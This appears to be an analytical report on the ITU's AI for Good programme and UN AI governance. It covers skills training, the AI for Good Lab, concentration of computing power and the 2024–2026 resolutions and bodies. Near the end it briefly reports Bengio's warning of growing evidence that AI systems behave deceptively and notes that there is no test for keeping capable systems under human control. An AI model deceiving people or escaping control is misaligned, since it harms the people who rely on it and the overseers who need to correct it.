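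Onoe argues that no country can build the entire AI supply chain alone, so countries should aim for a looser kind of sovereignty, in which they are free to choose whom they buy from and on what terms. Open models suit this approach. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further on local data. A ministry that does this doesn't have to send its records abroad, and the developer can't raise the price or switch the model off.

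According to The American Bazaar, Werner considers open-source AI critical to sovereign AI but wants to balance openness against security. That balance is hard to strike because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. This protects a poor country from being cut off, but it also protects a criminal who has stripped out the safeguards. Cartwright suggests combining openness with strong international standards. Standards could help a hospital choose a safe version of a model, but they won't restrain someone who doesn't want to follow them.

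### The AI Skills Coalition

The ITU's main training programme is the AI Skills Coalition. It has over 70 partner organisations and offers nearly 200 online courses in 13 languages, for everyone from schoolchildren to diplomats and researchers, according to Cartwright. In July 2026 ITU announced three more partners and sent the musician will.i.am, the Coalition's goodwill ambassador, to promote it at the summit.

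These numbers cover only what the Coalition offers. Neither Cartwright nor the press release gives the number of people who have enrolled, finished a course, or gone on to do something new with AI, so there is no public evidence yet that the Coalition has succeeded. Its format also limits whom it can reach. Only 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, by ITU's estimate, and the Coalition's 13 languages leave out most of the world's smaller ones. The Coalition could address both limits by training teachers who then teach offline in local languages, and ITU's newest programme includes some of this training.

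### The AI for Good Lab

On 8 July 2026, the ITU announced the AI for Good Lab, a package of help that governments can request. ITU's *AI for Good Lab Concept Note* (2026) divides it into three parts. The first is policy, where ITU staff help a government assess what it has and lacks, from data to laws, and draft a strategy. The second is skills, which brings together the Coalition's courses, hackathons, youth robotics contests and start-up support. The third is public infrastructure, a shared "sandbox" with computing power, datasets and open models where people can test a system before releasing it.

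Suppose Zambia wanted a model to recognise maize diseases from photographs. In the first two months, officials would choose the parts of the Lab they wanted, confirm a budget and name a contact. By the third month, they would have written a project proposal with the ITU, which would then allocate computing power and data. Training in months three and four would include 12 hours on AI readiness and practical sessions in the sandbox. Local teams would compete to build the model and test it under local conditions, and Zambia would present the results in month nine. In month ten, Zambia and the ITU would discuss whether to continue.

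That is quick for a project that has to collect its own photographs. A team could produce a decent prototype in that time, but farmers would hardly have a full growing season to use it. The concept note lists expected end results such as new datasets, winning hackathon entries and trained people, but sets no target for harvests saved or patients treated.

Zambia does have some experience to build on. It is one of ten countries with earlier sandbox projects listed in the ITU's *AI ambition to action*, along with Cameroon, India, Mozambique, Nepal, Peru, Tanzania, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe. The announcement says the Lab will help countries move beyond isolated pilots, but it reports no results from the pilots. Those results would be the best available test of Werner's approach, and the ITU should publish them.

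The funding rules are surprising for a programme aimed at poorer countries. The country pays for events, equipment, and ITU staff's travel and time on the project. It also makes a "voluntary contribution" to the ITU, although under the ITU's timetable, it announces the partnership only after confirming that the money has arrived. In return, the ITU helps to provide credits for computing power. A government that pays may take the project more seriously, but the countries with the least AI capacity will often be least able to pay. Unless a donor pays, the Lab will tend to help countries in the middle.

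### Does training change who owns AI?

The most serious objection to Werner's plan is that a country can train thousands of people and still own none of the chips, data or models they use. Computing credits don't change this, since they only give temporary access to computing power. Danish warns that developing countries could get stuck supplying data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In late 2024, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, according to *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance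 Report 2025* (2025).

Epoch AI points out, however, that most developers of the leading models don't own the chips they use. If they can build those models on rented chips, a start-up in Lusaka can build a crop model the same way. But the start-up is in a much weaker position than they are when the price goes up, and part of whatever it earns will always go to the chips' owner.

In remarks published by ITU, Bogdan-Martin said that without capacity "infrastructure sits idle", which is a fair reply to people who would put hardware first. A government that buys chips before it has engineers will waste the chips. But engineers without machines tend to leave. UNCTAD notes that multinationals draw talent away from domestic firms, and that skilled workers typically move from developing countries to developed ones. Poor countries can therefore end up paying to train workers for rich companies. Werner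 has no recorded answer to this problem. Even GZERO Media's *Live premiere from the UN*, an account of a panel presented with Microsoft, says that skills alone won't close the divide.

Some governments provide shared computing power, a middle way between renting it all and building it all. According to Brookings, India pays for a public pool of about 18,000 AI chips, sets the terms of access and subsidises their use by domestic start-ups and researchers. South Africa's publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing shares its machines with researchers across southern Africa. UNCTAD proposes a global facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share equipment that none of them would build alone. If governments agree to pay for a UN AI fund, it could support more such centres, which would give people trained by the ITU computing power to use in their own countries.

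## How AI for Good fits into the UN's work on AI governance

The proposal for a UN AI fund dates from 2024, when the UN produced four texts on AI in about six months. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, adopted two resolutions. A group of experts then reported to the Secretary-General, and governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. AI for Good was already seven years old, and none of the four texts put it in charge of anything. It shares aims with all four, and in July 2026 it ran back-to-back with the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

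### Two resolutions, one American and one Chinese

The US proposed the first, resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The draft listed 55 sponsors, not including China. By the day of adoption, China and 122 other countries had become co-sponsors, according to the German broadcaster DW.

In *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly resolved to narrow the AI divide and to promote trustworthy AI outside the military. It encouraged member states to test systems before release, let users and outsiders report faults, label AI-generated content where possible and train language models on more languages. Its strongest wording is that states should stop using systems that can't comply with international human rights law. The resolution also calls for helping developing countries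 with skills, data and computing power, but owners would transfer technology only "on mutually agreed terms", so they can refuse.

China led the second, resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It had over 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called the American resolution "more general" and said China's focused on capacity building. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) encourages richer countries to offer training, technical help and joint laboratories, and asks the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles that developing countries face. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The American text had similar wording, but Fu used the occasion to attack a proposed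 US rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI.

Both resolutions are recommendations and do not legally bind states. Their links to AI for Good are also weak. In the preamble to the American resolution, the Assembly takes note of the ITU's work with 40 UN bodies to run AI for Good, but in the Assembly's usage, taking note expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The Chinese resolution mentions a principle of "artificial intelligence for good for all" but does not name the ITU or its summit.

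### The Advisory Body and the Compact

The High-level Advisory Body on AI had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed them in October 2023 to advise in a personal capacity, so their conclusions do not bind any government.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, contains some of the best evidence for Werner's argument about inclusion. The body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7 ministers' statement of 2023 and the declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries and 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its Western group.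 Several of the initiatives came from groups that restrict their membership, so many absences were inevitable. The absences are still a good reason to hold some of the talks at the UN, where every state has a seat.

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue, twice a year
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network of centres for capacity building
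- a global fund for AI
- a common framework for training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

It listed AI for Good as one of four existing meetings that could support the policy dialogue. It also discussed stronger international powers, such as monitoring and enforcement, but left them for a time when the risks might be more acute.

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* on 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out. In its AI section, they committed to creating the panel and starting the dialogue. They were more cautious about the rest, calling on standards organisations to work together and asking the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" instead of setting up a fund. They gave the UN "an important role" in AI governance, alongside national and regional efforts. The AI section doesn't mention AI for Good. Elsewhere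 in the Compact, governments invited the ITU and other agencies to help carry it out "within their existing mandates", which gave the ITU work but no new powers.

In *Summit of the Future Explainer*, a September 2024 UN News article by Lennon, Werner says, "We've identified over 400 applications of AI across the UN system," with examples from managing natural hazards to monitoring human rights. On deepfakes and misinformation, he says, "We have to really collaborate on creating international AI standards." The article describes the Compact in Lennon's words, and Werner has no recorded opinion of it. Werner's figure of over 400 matches the annual survey that the ITU coordinates among UN agencies, which found 406 AI projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). These counts don't measure how well the projects worked.

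### Where the ITU's mandate comes from

In the same report to its members, the ITU describes its AI programme as "guided by" the resolution they passed in Bucharest in 2022 and "amplified by" the two General Assembly resolutions. That is a fair description, because the ITU has its own treaty and governing conference, and in both 2024 resolutions the Assembly asked UN agencies to act only within their existing mandates and resources. The ITU could have run the summit, written standards and offered courses even if the Assembly had never discussed AI.

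The Assembly's support still helps the ITU politically. In *AI for Good Virtual Media Roundtable*, Bogdan-Martin (2024) called the American resolution "historic" and said it reminded her of the ITU's own 2022 resolution. But political support hasn't paid for the work, and in 2026 the ITU's secretariat was asking its members for additional AI funding, according to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*.

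The ITU sometimes makes a larger claim for AI for Good. In a November 2025 submission to a UN commission, ITU (2025) quoted a conference summary that called the summit and similar forums "indispensable" and ideal for implementing the Compact. The quotation comes from the chair's summary of an event that the ITU helped to organise, so the endorsement has much less weight than a decision by governments.

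In November 2026, 179 states took part in the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, and their decisions determine the agency's work programmes (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that they agreed to advance AI standards. Setting standards is the ITU's usual work, and this agreement is a firmer basis for Werner's programme than anything the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

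### The standards exchange and the fund

The ITU moved quickly on the Advisory Body's idea for a standards exchange. The Advisory Body found that four international organisations had issued 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, but had not agreed on definitions of words like "fairness" and "safety". A company could meet one organisation's standard for a fair system and fail another's. The Advisory Body therefore wanted the exchange to keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality, and find gaps.

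In July 2025 the ITU held an International AI Standards Exchange at the summit and launched a database of the same name. By December the database listed over 700 standards and technical publications from the ITU and three partner organisations. It provides much of the register that the Advisory Body wanted and makes gaps easier to find, but a health ministry can't use it to judge which of two competing standards is better. The Advisory Body wanted companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel to debate such questions together, and a database can't replace that discussion. This part of the proposal is closest to Werner's own case for many voices.

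The fund has had less success. The Advisory Body proposed it to "put a floor under the AI divide" by paying for shared computing power, datasets and testing tools. It did not promise poor countries the most advanced chips, which even rich governments struggle to get. The Compact reduced the idea to a request for voluntary financing options, and the Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025 but not the fund. Without one, governments that can't afford the AI for Good Lab still have to find a donor.

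### The panel, the Dialogue and the summit

The Assembly set up the other two bodies on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 members who serve three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. UN staff can't join, which rules out Werner and his colleagues. The panel publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can present evidence to governments but can't tell them which laws to pass.

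The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other participants that lasts up to two days. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year. The Assembly decided to hold the first one back-to-back with AI for Good in Geneva in 2026, and the second alongside a different UN forum in New York in 2027. This schedule gave AI for Good a formal place in the UN's work on AI governance, but only as an adjacent event in 2026. The UN Secretary-General hosted the Dialogue with the ITU's support.

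The Dialogue is easy to confuse with the "AI Governance Dialogue" that the ITU held at its summit on 10 July 2025, six weeks before the Assembly's decision. In the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) wrote that "Governance that affects all should be shaped by all", which is close to Werner's position. The statement records the co-chairs' vision, and governments did not negotiate it.

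The UN's Dialogue took place on 6–7 July 2026, and ITU said afterwards that it "gave every country a voice in shaping the future of AI". Every country could attend, which is an improvement on the seven initiatives that left out 118 of them, but it is less clear how much influence they had. The Assembly asked the first Dialogue only for a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. Any agreement on priorities has to wait for the second Dialogue, in May 2027, whose co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings". The Assembly will review the Compact at its session beginning in September 2027 and can decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue, so the forum could close when some countries have only just begun to take part.

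### What governments and UN bodies disagree about

Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, saw the 2025 resolution as a substantive step at a time when consensus was rare. But the consensus was fragile. In March 2024 the US ambassador had told the Assembly that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. But after the change of administration, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected international bodies' attempts to centralize control of AI governance. In February 2026 the US voted against appointing the panel's 40 members, although a large majority approved them.

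China wants the UN to do more. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported talks within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI. China's 2024 General Assembly resolution supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, not in regulating AI, though it is sometimes read more broadly. In 2025 China also proposed a body outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and suggested basing it in Shanghai.

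Developing countries have reason to work with both the US and China. Zambia sponsored the American resolution and co-hosted a meeting on AI capacity building with China, recorded in UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. Werner's programme suits such countries because training and technical standards don't require them to choose a side. But a forum that avoids the dispute between the US and China can't settle it. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, said before the Dialogue that the developers of the most advanced AI were basically concentrated in those two countries.

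Inside the UN, the ITU shares its role with the Secretariat, the staff who answer to the Secretary-General. The Advisory Body wanted the AI office to report directly to the Secretary-General so that no single part of the UN would own it. The Secretariat now has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which co-chairs the UN's working group on digital technologies with the ITU. That group has an AI subgroup, which the ITU, the Office and UNESCO lead together. The ITU and UNESCO also run an older group on AI for more than 50 UN bodies. The subgroup and the older group now hold regular joint meetings, which is sensible but also suggests that one group might be enough. Because the groups overlap, a small government looking for help has more offices to approach and no obvious place to start.

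None of these bodies can make a company or a state change an AI system, so the UN's work depends on governments and companies choosing to follow it. Werner's preferred tool, the voluntary standard, has the same weakness. The lack of binding force also helps to explain why the US and China could support each other's resolutions in 2024, since neither gave up anything by doing so.

### Werner's optimism and the panel's warnings

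In Cartwright's article, Werner says that the focus of government summits has shifted from existential risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit, to innovation and investment at the later meetings in Korea and France, to impact at those in India and Africa. "The pendulum swings between optimism and caution, between innovation and regulation," he says, while AI for Good has tried to stay with practical solutions.

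Werner is right about the general trend, but he oversimplifies it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed commitments on the safety of their most advanced models, so that meeting was also about caution. And his pendulum comparison doesn't fit, because the movement he describes goes only from caution towards optimism.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July 2026, offering a "balanced analysis" of the technology's risks and opportunities. It warned that AI was developing far faster than governments could regulate it, according to the news agency IPS (2026). Just before the Dialogue, Kawamori interviewed the panel's co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. Ressa said that "the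 cost of waiting is rising". Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

That same week, Werner told GZERO Media (2026), "Where you look is where you go." GZERO Media took this as a call to invest in AI for global problems instead of focusing only on the risks. It also reports his explanation of why optimism about AI is growing in many developing countries while scepticism rises in Europe and North America. A mother with no doctor nearby has good reason for optimism, because she has more to gain from a medical chatbot than a patient in Geneva does.

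Driving and motorcycling instructors give similar advice because people tend to steer towards whatever they stare at. The advice helps only when someone has already spotted the hazard, so it doesn't address Bengio's concern that scientists don't yet understand AI systems well enough to rule out the worst outcomes.

Werner acknowledges that AI has risks. According to AI for Good's summary of his 2023 speech in Cannes, he called the potential for misuse a cause for concern, and in UN News he worried about deepfakes. In an older IT-Online article, he stressed that positive uses far outnumber negative ones. That may well be true, but it doesn't resolve Bengio's concern, because one catastrophe could outweigh many useful applications. Werner has no recorded reply to the panel.

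Werner and the panel agree on the AI divide. The panel found that countries would not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invested in infrastructure, skills, governance and cooperation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. They differ over how much attention the dangers need, and this affects how far his usual remedy, technical standards, can go. Engineers can write a standard for a skin cancer app because they can test its answers against a doctor's diagnosis. They have no comparable test for whether a much more capable system will stay under human control, and the ITU can't set a standard for that until researchers develop such a test.
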